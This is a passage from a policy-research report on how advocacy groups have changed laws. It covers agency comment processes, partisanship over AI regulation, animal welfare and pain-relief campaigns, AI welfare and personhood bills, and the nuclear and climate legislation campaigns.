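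The better test is whether a comment fairly describes the policies its author dislikes. By that test, most campaigning organisations are issue advocates, which is not dishonest if they are open about it. But if a group presents itself as neutral while leaving out the options it opposes, a regulator who finds out has reason to discount everything else the group sends, including its accurate claims.

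Honest brokers may gain trust more easily. In the congressional trial of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, offices that worked with researchers trained in this role wrote more bills containing research language. The trial did not compare these researchers with ones who openly argued for a policy, so it cannot show which role changes more laws. An honest broker also gives up control over the result, because a policymaker who is shown several options fairly may choose the one that does least for animals or future people. A group could fund independent researchers to compare the options and make its own case separately, as long as it discloses the funding.

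### What agencies do with comments

In a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But officials may prefer to remember themselves as persuaded by facts, so it is better to look at what agencies changed.

Love (2026) studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text of the rule did not change. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to show a court that they considered the objections, while keeping their freedom to decide. A group named in a final rule should therefore check whether the wording changed before telling donors it had influence.

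The remaining third doesn't measure influence either, because an agency might have made some of those changes anyway or in response to somebody else. A comment can also prevent a change the agency was considering, and the text wouldn't show this.

Agencies' responses also depend on the kind of request. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. They did so more than half the time when commenters asked for clearer wording, and significantly less often when commenters asked for a change of substance. Agencies replied at length to objections about their legal authority but rarely changed the policy in response.

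Such objections can still be useful later. According to *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025), organised interests often submit enormous comments that seem intended to put arguments on record for a future lawsuit. A small group that might go to court has a similar reason to file a thorough comment, even if it expects the agency to reject it.

Mass-comment campaigns, in which thousands of people send the same or nearly the same text, have a weaker record. Holm and Goodwin report that these comments tend to contain little new information, and earlier research cited by Tran and colleagues found that they had little measurable influence on final rules. *Policy Influence* investigates whether they might work indirectly, by alerting the elected politicians who oversee the agency. A group with 5,000 willing supporters probably has better uses for them, such as calling legislators.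 In the experiment on Michigan's anti-bullying bill, planning only a few dozen calls to each legislator raised support for the bill.

Other countries' consultations on AI give small groups an opportunity, but little reason for optimism. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared one consultation each in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, few enough that officials could easily have read them all.

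Colombia gave people just over a week to respond to its draft plan and published the final version six days after the deadline, with the draft's structure and content intact. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had incorporated contributions, but the plan did not show which. The American agency said it had listened to concerns but did not explain how they affected its report. Australia did more by holding town halls and roundtables, publishing a response that linked concerns to planned measures, and setting up a temporary expert group to help design safeguards.

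Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policy in response. That is a little harsh on Australia, which set up an expert group, although the group was temporary and a modest result. They also relied largely on what governments chose to publish, so they could have missed a comment that changed an official's mind without this being made public.

### Does Congress follow public discussion of AI?

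Groups that spend money on publicity assume that politicians notice what the public is talking about. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested this with 4.9 million public posts about AI on Twitter (now X) and 1,477 by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. It used time-series analysis to check whether a rise in one set of posts coincided with or came before a rise in the other.

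In weeks when public posting about AI rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized fluctuation, members of Congress posted about it 22% more than usual. The reverse effect was about 2%, which suggests that Congress was following the public. A second analysis of later weeks, which included *New York Times* coverage, gave a similar result.

All the members of Congress together posted about AI fewer than seven times in an average week, so a 22% rise is only about one and a half extra posts a week. Posting more about AI also doesn't mean that members will vote differently. And Schiff warns that an outside event could have prompted both groups to post, with Congress reacting a little later.

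The estimated effect also varied by subject. Public posts about AI and the economy predicted a 20% rise in congressional posts on the same theme. The estimate for ethics was 13%, but chance could easily account for it, so the study doesn't show whether public posts had an effect there. During these years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI posts to about half, while its share of the public's AI posts rose only from about 5% or 6% to 8%. Something other than public posting, perhaps experts, the press or congressional staff, must have driven most of the growth in Congress.

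People who used the #AI hashtag in 2017 were not typical voters, and the data end three years before ChatGPT, so the pattern may not hold today.

### How AI became a partisan matter

Attention from politicians can hurt a cause if it divides them along party lines. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studied how this happened to AI, using a survey of American state legislators and the history of laws in three states. Of the 7,355 legislators invited to take part from December 2021, 129 did. Those who answered may have been unusually interested in AI, and 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

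The parties agreed on general questions. Overall, 65% of legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. When they had to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that its benefits were tremendous and its risks fairly easy to address.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how to oversee AI and about particular uses of it. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

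Laws in Idaho and Illinois show how a sponsor could avoid or provoke this division. In 2019 a Republican in Idaho proposed a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The bill first required proof that the software was free from bias, which started an argument about race. He removed that requirement but kept a rule letting the public inspect how the software worked, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews had support from both parties, but two years later some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race.

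The choice of allies also seems to have mattered. In Colorado in 2021, insurers opposed a bill on AI in insurance while civil rights and consumer groups supported it, no academics testified, and the vote split along party lines. The next year, six academics testified for limits on facial recognition in policing and schools, and more Republicans voted in favour. But the bills differed in other ways. The second concerned public bodies, and users of the technology disagreed among themselves. Still, legislators from both parties said in the survey that they would listen to academics on AI's ethical and social effects, ranking them second on average out of seven sources of advice.

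Industry can also be an unexpected ally. The trade association for bail insurers helped draft the Idaho bill because software that led courts to release more people without bail threatened its members' business. An AI safety group could look for industries in a similar position, though their support may last only as long as the threat to their profits.

Jacobson and colleagues call one of these tactics "subsystem shopping", which means attaching a new issue to the least divided area of policy. Advocates for possible AI minds might, for example, begin with standards for scientific research and avoid the argument over legal rights. The drawback is that the version both parties accept is often weaker. Idaho's law let people inspect the software but did not require anyone to show that it was fair.

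Legislators may also have agreed in 2021 partly because the questions were vague. It is easier to agree in a survey that the risks are a major concern than to name one and propose a remedy that somebody will oppose. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of 18 state AI committees and found that the reports consistently emphasised benefits over risks and discussed the risks only briefly.

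Jacobson and colleagues think agreement has become harder to reach since 2022, as AI companies have organised their lobbying and proposals have become more demanding. Their study covers only laws that passed, so it cannot show how many bills failed because of partisanship. Conservatives and progressives still joined the 2026 coalition for human control of AI. That coalition agreed on principles, and the Illinois case suggests that its members will find it harder to stay together once they have to decide who must report what to whom.

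## Campaigns for laws that reduce suffering

For decades, campaigners for animals and for people in pain have asked governments for specific laws. Their record therefore covers stages that AI campaigns have barely reached, such as enforcement, attempts at repeal, and promises that governments abandon.

### An expert review of octopuses and crabs

While Britain belonged to the European Union, an EU treaty required it to consider the welfare of animals as sentient beings when making certain policies. That duty ended when Britain left, and animal charities wanted a national law to replace it. According to World Animal Protection, more than 40 charities formed a coalition in 2019 and gave the prime minister a petition with over 100,000 signatures. The government announced in November 2019 that it would legislate, but the bill it eventually introduced covered only animals with backbones.

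Crustacean Compassion, a small British charity, wanted crabs and lobsters included in the UK's Sentience Bill. Eurogroup for Animals' *UK Sentience Bill passes final stages to recognise decapod and cephalopod sentience* describes the charity's petition, which gained almost 60,000 signatures, and an open letter signed by the British Veterinary Association, among others. The government commissioned a team at the London School of Economics (LSE) to review the science.

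*Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) defines sentience as the capacity to have feelings, such as pain or pleasure. It draws on more than 300 studies and judges each group of animals against eight criteria. Some criteria concern anatomy, such as whether the animal has nociceptors (nerve cells that detect damage) and whether these connect to brain regions that combine information. Others concern behaviour, such as whether painkillers change an animal's responses, or whether it weighs a threat against the chance of a reward. No single criterion proves sentience. High confidence that a group meets at least three criteria counts as substantial evidence, at least five as strong evidence, and at least seven as very strong evidence.

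Octopuses reached seven, true crabs five, and the group that includes lobsters and crayfish three. A large family of shrimps reached only one, because hardly anybody had studied it. Birch and colleagues still recommended protecting all decapods (crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives) and all cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). They noted that British law already protects every vertebrate based on research on a few laboratory species, such as rats. Their recommendation gave ministers a simple rule to adopt and saved campaigners from arguing for one species at a time.

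The government accepted the broad rule on 19 November 2021, and the UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* became law the following April. The act requires ministers to set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether the government has properly considered animal welfare in any of its policies. Ministers then have three months to respond to Parliament, not counting its longer breaks. The act does not make it illegal to hurt a crab. In its announcement, reproduced in Solway Firth Partnership's *Lobsters, octopus and crabs recognised as sentient beings*, the government promised that the change would not affect existing laws or industry practices such as fishing, so the industry had little reason to oppose it.

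LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) credits the review with the law's wider scope. But UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill completes passage through Parliament* (2022) reports that members across the House of Lords had already called for these animals to be added, and a government that pays for a review is usually open to its conclusion. So the review is probably a better explanation for why the law covers all decapods than for why it covers any of them. The petition may have helped bring about the review, but nobody has shown that it did.

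The recommendations that would have cost someone money fared worse. Birch and colleagues wanted these animals covered by the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes cruelty an offence. They also wanted to ban selling live crabs and lobsters to untrained people, and boiling them alive wherever a more humane method is available. In 2026, Crustacean Compassion was still campaigning for coverage under the Act in *Join the #PodSquad*.

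### Using a law that already exists

The Animal Law Foundation, a legal charity, argued that boiling lobsters alive was already illegal. British regulations forbid causing avoidable pain when killing an animal, and their wording covers crustaceans. As UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) explains, a competent person can kill a lobster in ten seconds by splitting its body, while boiling can take several minutes. The foundation concluded that the extra suffering was avoidable. According to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025), the foundation put this argument to Defra, the department responsible for animal welfare, and made clear it would go to court if necessary.

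In December 2025, Defra promised guidance stating that live boiling is not an acceptable way to kill crabs and lobsters. Crustacean Compassion celebrated the promise in *Campaigners celebrate animal welfare win to ban boiling crabs and lobsters alive* (2025), so at least two groups can claim credit for it, but neither can show what Defra would have done without them. The government had also recognized these animals as sentient in 2022, which made its old position harder to defend.

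Defra's promise came without a timetable. SAGB (2026), the trade body for British shellfish, accepted in January that the regulations seemed to apply, but noted that the government had never explained what they meant in practice. In July, the foundation and its allies asked the Welsh government to issue its own guidance, still citing Defra's promise as support. Local authorities enforce the rules, and without guidance their inspectors have little reason to start a dispute with a restaurant over lobsters. The legal route meant the campaigners didn't need a vote in Parliament, but it left them dependent on officials to act.

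### California's Proposition 12

California lets citizens propose a law and put it directly to voters. In 2018, 63% of them approved Proposition 12, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*. The law bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces. The campaign page *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill* quotes part of the state's definition, which covers confinement that stops an animal from lying down, standing up, stretching its limbs or turning around.

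The sales ban applies no matter where the animal was raised. California buys nearly all its pork from other states, so most of the farmers who had to change their barns could not vote on the measure. Pork producers challenged it in court, but the US Supreme Court upheld it in 2023, and the state has fully enforced the pork rules since 2024.

The producers then turned to Congress. Their proposal, the Save Our Bacon Act, would stop states from setting such conditions on meat produced elsewhere. Its supporters put nearly identical language into the farm bill, which renews American agricultural programmes. A bipartisan group tried to remove that language, but the committee that controls debate blocked a vote on their amendment. The House passed the bill by 224 to 200 on 30 April 2026 (Animal Legal Defense Fund, *OPPOSE*, 2026). The Senate's agriculture committee approved a version without that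 language by 12 votes to 11 (Amundson and Block, 2026).

On 6 December, the leaders of both agriculture committees published a compromise that also left it out (SEJ, *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line*, 2026). Congress has yet to pass the compromise, but *Farm Bill 2.0 could arrive by Christmas* (Bergmeier, 2026) describes hopes that Congress will pass it before Christmas.

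Proposition 12 survived partly because some farmers now want to keep it. Farmers who have paid for larger pens would lose an advantage if cheaper pork could enter California again. Brent Hershey, a Pennsylvania pig farmer whose business meets the Californian standard, has travelled to Washington at least five times to speak to lawmakers. He told Sentient that the issue had caused "absolute civil war in the pig industry". Lewison's *Prop 12 bill is a win-win for ag* supports overriding the law and questions how far the new lobby for producers like Hershey represents them, since it is fronted by an attorney with ties to animal rights causes.

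Another explanation is the Senate's rules, which let opponents block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Sentient reported that the override seemed too controversial to reach that number. The animal groups were also defending an existing law, an advantage that industry usually has. But the National Pork Producers Council said it would keep pressing for a federal solution, according to Southeast AgNET's *National Pork Producers Council Expresses Disappointment* (2026). *Ag chairmen address omission of Save Our Bacon* (Hoffmann, 2026) reports that the compromise also orders government studies of how such state laws affect producers, consumers, trade between states, market concentration and food prices. That list omits the effect on the pigs, so the studies may give supporters of the next override attempt better evidence than they give its opponents.

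### Two Swiss votes

Swiss campaigners can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures. Sentience Politics, an animal advocacy group, used this procedure to propose ending factory farming. Its initiative would have given farms up to 25 years to meet at least 2018 organic standards and applied similar rules to imported food. The government opposed it but suggested a weaker amendment, which parliament rejected. In September 2022, about 63% of voters voted against the initiative.

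The share of Swiss voters who rejected their measure was almost exactly the share of Californians who approved theirs. The Californian measure covered a few kinds of confinement and put most of its costs on pig farmers in other states. The Swiss one covered all farm animals, and its opponents could point to familiar local farms and higher prices in the shops. Swiss voters may also have felt that their country, which already limits the number of animals on a farm, had done enough. The result gives reason for caution about polls. Almost half of respondents to an American survey by the Sentience Institute agreed with banning factory farming altogether, but agreeing in a survey doesn't commit anyone to paying for a ban.

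A smaller Swiss campaign got a law passed by compromising before the vote. In 2016 the Effective Altruism Foundation, the parent of what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, launched an initiative asking the city of Zurich to spend 1% of its budget on effective development aid. The organisers negotiated a counterproposal with the city council and withdrew their own version. In November 2019, 70% of voters approved the counterproposal, which raised the city's aid budget from about $3 million a year to about $8 million and told officials to consider research on cost-effectiveness when allocating the money.

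The organisers put their costs at a little over $200,000, most of it the value of staff time. Even if there was an 80% chance that Zurich would have raised its aid just as much without them, the campaign's expected effect would be $1 million of extra aid a year (0.2 × $5 million). This public money had other possible uses, so the gain depends on whether the city chooses better projects than it would have funded otherwise. Still, the threat of a vote gave a small group bargaining power that most lobbyists for distant beneficiaries lack.

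### Petitions and consultations

The European Union has a weaker form of direct democracy. If a million citizens sign a European Citizens' Initiative, the European Commission has to reply, but it does not have to propose a law. "End the Cage Age", an initiative to end the caging of farmed animals, collected nearly 1.4 million valid signatures. In June 2021 the Commission promised that by the end of 2023 it would propose a law to phase out cages.

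The Commission also held a public consultation on its plans to revise EU animal welfare law. Animal Ask, which researches policy goals for animal charities, reports that the consultation drew 59,281 responses and overwhelming support for phasing out cages. But the Commission postponed everything except a reform of animal transport. Animal Ask thinks lobbying by the meat industry may have been responsible, and adds that food prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine. The initiative's organisers took the Commission to court in 2024, and the Commission consulted the public again in 2025, but no EU law phasing out cages has followed.

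Even the promise may not be entirely due to the petition, since the Commission had announced a review of its animal welfare laws before the organisers submitted their signatures. Petitions remain popular partly because they are easy to start. Faunalytics' *Pathways To Impact*, a survey of more than 190 animal groups in 84 countries, found advocates more open to policy work than to campaigns against companies, partly because tactics such as petitions need less professional expertise.

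Large consultations elsewhere have a similar record. When the British government proposed a ban on exporting live farm animals for slaughter and fattening, it received 11,395 responses, of which 7,445 were identical messages from a campaign by the RSPCA, Britain's largest animal charity. A Compassion in World Farming petition with 111,295 signatures counted as one response. The government kept the ban, and Parliament passed it in 2024. Animal Ask believes that the RSPCA played a large part, but ministers had proposed the ban before anyone replied, so the campaign can at most have stopped them from dropping or weakening it. Farmers objected to the proposed limits on journey times, and the government raised the limit for newly weaned pigs from 6 hours to 12.

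A proposal for compulsory animal welfare labels on food also had broad public support. The government dropped it after a coalition of industry groups complained about the cost.

Animal Ask sees more promise in consultations that few people notice. A draft plan to protect ospreys and sea eagles in South Australia received 26 submissions. Only one asked officials to name tourism as a threat, and they did. In Canada, a consultation on the nutrients in fish feed received six written comments, five from the feed industry and one from a university. An animal group could have argued for feeds that use fewer wild fish. Singapore approved 16 species of insects for people to eat after a consultation that received 53 responses. Even a petition against the idea contained no argument about the insects' welfare.

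These examples are few, and Animal Ask chose some of them because its staff already knew them. But they agree with research it cites by Todorova, who found that interest groups influenced EU consultations most when they raised technical points without trying to change the main political aims. Quittkat and Kotzian found that taking part in open consultations also leads to more invitations to closed ones.

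### Morphine in India

The obstacle for India's pain relief campaign was a strict 1985 narcotics law that had made morphine very hard to supply, even though hardly anybody wanted cancer patients to suffer. A hospital could need several licences from different departments, all valid at the same time, and a mistake could lead to a long prison sentence. Many pharmacies stopped stocking the drug, and medical use collapsed.

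Palliative care doctors, including M. R. Rajagopal of the charity Pallium India, spent almost two decades trying to change this. They first persuaded individual states to simplify their rules, which also let them show that hospitals could handle morphine safely. They then worked with lawyers and officials on a national amendment, which Parliament passed in February 2014, shortly before a general election. It created a category of "essential narcotic drugs" and moved control of them from the states to the central government, so that one licence could replace many.

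Others besides the doctors had also put pressure on the government. Palliative care specialists had taken it to the Supreme Court, and Human Rights Watch had published evidence of untreated pain. But the amendment closely followed what the doctors had requested, and no industry or party had its own reason to want it. Crediting the campaign is therefore easier to defend here than in the European cases.

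Enforcement was slower because the central government had to write new rules, state officials had to learn them, and many doctors had never been trained to prescribe morphine or still feared addiction. The simpler licence did not help patients in districts where no doctor was willing to prescribe the drug.

OPIS, which has also campaigned for wider access to morphine in poorer countries, proposes legal access to psilocybin and LSD for people with cluster headaches. If a government accepted this proposal, patients would still need a legal supply of the drug and a doctor willing to prescribe it. A group with a small budget should plan for both needs before the law passes, because donors and journalists tend to lose interest afterwards.

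### Which tactics produced laws

| Campaign | Main tactic | Formal result | Effect on practice | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK sentience law | Expert review, with a petition | Law in 2022 | Little so far | Ministers were already willing, and it cost industry nothing |
| Live boiling in Britain | Legal threat | Promise of guidance in 2025 | Unclear | The 2022 law had already weakened the case for boiling |
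| Proposition 12 | Direct vote | Law in 2018, upheld in 2023 | Sellers have to meet the standard | Companies were already moving away from small cages |
| Swiss factory farming | Direct vote | Defeat in 2022 | None | A narrower measure might have passed |
| Zurich aid | Threat of a vote, then a compromise | Law in 2019 | About $5 million more aid a year | The city might have raised aid anyway |
| End the Cage Age | Petition | Promise in 2021, missed in 2023 | None through EU law | The Commission was already reviewing its rules |
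| Morphine in India | Long-term work by doctors | Law in 2014 | Slow and uneven | Court action and foreign pressure |

A campaign's legal procedure matters as much as its number of supporters. End the Cage Age and Proposition 12 each mobilised more than a million people, but End the Cage Age was a petition that only required officials to respond, while Proposition 12 was a ballot measure that became law when voters approved it. However, direct votes are unavailable in most countries and expensive in large American states, and a heavy defeat can give politicians a reason to avoid the subject for years.

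Expert work succeeded in Britain and India on requests that few people opposed. That fits the field experiments, in which information most clearly affected cheap and uncontroversial policies. Neither case is evidence that a good report can overcome an industry with a lot to lose. Both campaigns are also well known, and many other groups must have commissioned careful reports that ministers didn't read.

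### Possible suffering in AI systems

Nobody knows whether any AI system can suffer, and those who take the possibility seriously have asked for different things. In a 2024 report with academic colleagues, the research non-profit Eleos AI asked AI companies to acknowledge that the welfare of AI systems is a serious question, to assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and to prepare policies in case they find some. None of these steps needs a new law. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger went much further in 2021, calling for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. The rights that the Sentience Institute wants would also cover any sentient machines.

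Some American states have instead passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Idaho's 2022 law also denies it to animals, natural features and objects. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023, and Utah did in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or running companies. A Missouri bill from the same year had a similar aim. State legislators who want such a law can now start from the Future of Life Institute's model legislation.

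Some of these measures damage the cause of AI welfare more than others. A state can protect a being without making it a legal person, as British law does for dogs, so Utah's law would still leave room for a rule against cruelty to sentient machines. Declaring that AI is not sentient does more damage, because welfare laws usually depend on sentience. Under Britain's Animal Welfare Act, ministers can extend protection to new kinds of animals only if scientific evidence satisfies them that those animals can feel pain or suffer. Ohio's bill would declare AI non-sentient by statute, whatever researchers later discovered.

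The best argument for acting early is that companies have less to lose from a law before they have built an industry. Washington and California banned octopus farming in 2024, when neither state had an octopus farm. Insects in Singapore had no advocates at the same stage, and companies there can now build a business on selling them. Some early requests may also be popular. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, 69% of American adults supported a ban on developing sentient AI, while 38% supported legal rights for AI that was sentient. Support for rights was much lower in the poll that Brakel cites, but that poll was about "advanced" systems, and respondents were not told to assume that the systems could feel.

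Unlike farmed octopus, AI systems are already on sale to enormous numbers of people. The companies selling them could not easily show that a ban on sentient AI would spare their current products, so they would have good reason to fight any definition of sentience that might include those products.

The argument against early advocacy is that it draws attention to an unpopular idea before there is enough evidence to support it. A legislator who hears about rights for chatbots may respond with a ban on such rights, which would then be hard to repeal. Early campaigners could also divide the AI safety movement, parts of which oppose personhood for AI.

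The history of the state laws only partly supports this worry. Idaho passed its law before ChatGPT was released, when few people had heard of AI welfare. The law lists AI with animals and natural features, which suggests that legislators were reacting largely to campaigns for the rights of animals and rivers. The Ohio and Missouri bills fit the backfire theory better because they focus on AI and came after AI welfare had become better known. But their sponsors also wanted to keep companies responsible for harm from their products, and news about people forming relationships with chatbots could have prompted the same bills without any advocacy.

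The main danger seems to be in asking for rights or personhood, so a group could begin with requests that mention neither. It could ask a research agency to fund work on detecting sentience in software, or ask a government to commission a review like the one by Birch and colleagues, with criteria published in advance. Britain's sentience act lets ministers add more invertebrates by regulation, with Parliament's approval, and a similar procedure for AI would leave the decision open until there was evidence to consider. Where a legislature is already debating a personhood ban, the most useful request may be a small amendment that removes any statement about sentience but keeps the liability rules, so that lawmakers who mainly want companies to pay for harm would lose nothing by accepting it.

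## Scientists and campaigners on nuclear, climate and other long-term risks

Campaigners on long-term risks usually can't show legislators the harm they want to prevent, because the worst of it has not happened yet. They have still changed laws, and the best-documented cases concern atomic energy in the United States and climate change in Britain.

### The atomic scientists in Washington

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Truman asked Congress to decide quickly who would control atomic energy. The War Department had helped draft the proposed law, the May-Johnson bill. It would have given a new commission sweeping powers over research, materials and patents, and military officers could have run the commission in some circumstances. Scientists who shared restricted information would have risked prison, though accounts differ on whether the maximum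 sentence was five or ten years.

Many scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, feared that the bill would ruin their field. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how Representative Andrew May allowed only one day of public hearings and filled it with witnesses close to the military. The physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues protested to Congress and the public until May added a second day.

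The army had gathered the scientists in a few large laboratories, which made it easier for them to organise. According to Garisto, a science writer, scientists in Chicago sent telegrams to Los Alamos, and those at Oak Ridge telephoned New York. By the end of October, scientists at the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The scientists wanted civilian control, less secrecy in research and international control of atomic weapons.

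The scientists' new federation started with a small office and one secretary, and Time's *The atom bomb ended the war and changed the world* described its young lobbyists as almost broke. But the public was fascinated by the scientists, and hardly anyone in Congress understood the subject. The League of Women Voters and a large union federation supported them, and Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor, helped with the legal arguments.

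Truman withdrew his support for the bill by the end of November. A Senate committee under Brien McMahon then spent weeks learning nuclear physics, with the Manhattan Project physicist Edward Condon as its adviser. In effect, the scientists were giving a willing senator a legislative subsidy. McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December, and Truman signed an amended version on 1 August 1946.

The McMahon Act, formally the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, gave the scientists much of what they wanted. It put five civilian commissioners in charge of atomic research, materials and weapons, and the new commission set up national laboratories. Congress passed the act while acknowledging in its opening section that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society.

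The scientists had much less success on secrecy. McMahon's first draft reflected their views, but according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, last-minute changes added harsh punishments for passing on nuclear secrets. Garisto connects the tighter rules to a spying case that February. The Act also ended wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain, so the museum overstates the case when it says the Act relaxed the limits on sharing knowledge.

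Civilian control of the weapons themselves did not last either. The commission kept almost the whole stockpile under Truman, but the military took custody of nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onward. It still needed the president's authority to use one.

International control failed. The United States took a plan to the United Nations in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb in 1949. The scientists could meet senators three times a week but had no comparable way to influence the Soviet government.

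The Federation of American Scientists, the successor to the scientists' lobby, says in *Our History* that it was instrumental in passing the domestic law, the McMahon Act. Some senators also disliked that the earlier May-Johnson bill left room for military control, and one of Truman's own aides listed its faults for him. The scientists themselves were divided. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence all found the bill acceptable. The Senate might have amended the bill without any campaign. But the president changed his mind within eight weeks of the first protests, and the replacement bill closely matched the scientists' requests, which is better evidence of influence than most lobbies have.

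### The Big Ask and the Climate Change Act

In 2004 the British government was likely to miss its target for cutting carbon dioxide by 2010. Bryony Worthington, a campaigner at the environmental group Friends of the Earth, thought a target for a single year was the wrong tool anyway. Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and promises to reach 80 in five years. If it cuts 4 units every year, it emits 440 units in total (96 + 92 + 88 + 84 + 80). If it does nothing for four years and makes the whole cut in the fifth, it emits 480 units and still meets its target.

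Worthington wanted legal limits, called carbon budgets, on total emissions in each five-year period. Friends of the Earth turned this into a simpler request, a law requiring cuts of at least 3% every year. Cutting emissions by 3% a year from 2005 would leave them at about a quarter of their starting level by 2050 (0.97⁴⁵ ≈ 0.25).

*Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, by Carter and Childs, gives the most detailed history of the campaign, which the group called the Big Ask. At first, WWF and the bird charity RSPB preferred to wait, and Greenpeace rejected the idea. Friends of the Earth went ahead alone and closed many of its other campaigns to pay for the Big Ask. Its parliamentary campaigner, Martyn Williams, wrote a two-page draft bill, which backbenchers from the three main parties introduced in 2005. The draft did not specify how the government should cut emissions. The group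 did not even rule out nuclear power, because a row over that would have lost it supporters.

The group then asked people to send postcards urging their own MPs to sign a parliamentary motion supporting the bill. About 200 postcards seemed enough to persuade one MP, so local groups spread their efforts across constituencies instead of collecting thousands in a few friendly ones. By November 2006, about 130,000 people had written and 412 MPs, or 64% of the House of Commons, had signed.

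lgonza, who co-wrote a comparison of British campaigns on the EA Forum, estimates that Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff, 10 to 20 of whom worked on Parliament. Signing such a motion commits an MP to very little, according to the same comparison.

About 380 MPs had signed by 1 September 2006, but the government still saw no need for a law. That day David Cameron, who had become Conservative leader the previous December and wanted to modernise his party's image, publicly backed the bill. The Liberal Democrats backed it too. David Miliband, the Labour environment secretary, said privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea". He announced a bill within six weeks.

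In *Explaining Radical Policy Change*, Carter and Jacobs call this a "competitive consensus", in which the parties agreed on the goal and competed to look greener. Ministers had also encouraged outside pressure. In December 2005 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, invited environmental groups to Downing Street and urged them to build a mass campaign, which would make stronger policy easier to justify. Tony Blair encouraged business leaders to write him a public letter demanding action.

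Both histories have an author who took part in the events. Childs helped to run the Big Ask, and Jacobs advised Brown. Jacobs had less reason to flatter Friends of the Earth, but he and Carter still call it the main outside force in bringing the problem, the solution and the politics together. Without the campaign, Miliband might have chosen a different policy. In July 2006 he was publicly considering personal carbon budgets, and his advisers doubted that a climate law was the right choice. Rising public concern would probably have produced stronger climate policy of some kind anyway. The campaign's clearest effect was to make that policy a law with binding targets, and Cameron's support best explains why the government accepted it so quickly.

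Friends of the Earth kept lobbying while the bill went through Parliament. It wanted emissions cut by 80% by 2050 instead of 60%, and got this after more than 80 Labour MPs demanded it and the new Committee on Climate Change recommended it. The government refused to set binding annual targets because one cold winter could cause it to miss them. Worthington, whom Miliband had by then recruited to help draft the bill, thought annual targets were a distraction. MPs approved the bill in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) gives the vote as 465 to 5, probably because it includes the two MPs on each side who count the votes.

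The government delivered less than it promised on the group's other demand, to include aviation and shipping. Ministers said in 2008 that the law would cover these emissions, but the first five carbon budgets only left room for them and did not count them.

The Act changed later decisions. Carter and Jacobs compare the government's climate plans of March 2006 and July 2009. New measures in the first would have saved 2 to 3 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, and those in the second over 9 million, though new European Union targets account for part of the increase. Court rulings are more direct evidence of the Act's effect. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plan for meeting a carbon budget was unlawful, and ministers had to write another. Ministers can still ignore the committee's advice, and have done so on diets and airport expansion.

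The Act also influenced laws abroad. Carbon Brief counts 69 countries with comparable framework laws, up from four in 2008. Some of these laws, including New Zealand's, are explicitly based on the British one.

The agreement between the parties lasted well over a decade but has now ended. The Conservatives promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act, and Reform UK also wants to drop the national target. A law meant to guide policy until 2050 could therefore end after one election. In 2026 MPs approved a new carbon budget over the opposition of both parties, as Holder reports in *'A decisive moment': MPs back new 2040 climate target*. The budget requires an 87% cut in emissions for 2038 to 2042, according to CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*.

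Friends of the Earth was not well prepared to defend or enforce the Climate Change Act. After it passed in 2008, some campaigners wanted to help put it into practice, but colleagues whose own issues had lost funding to the Big Ask campaign wanted their turn, and the organisation moved on to rainforests and food.

### Giving future people a voice in government

Some advocates ask for an institution that will represent future people on every subject, rather than a law on one risk. The easiest kind to set up is probably an all-party parliamentary group, an informal club of British MPs and peers with an official name but no powers. Two Cambridge students, Natalie Jones and Tildy Stokes, founded one for future generations in 2017.

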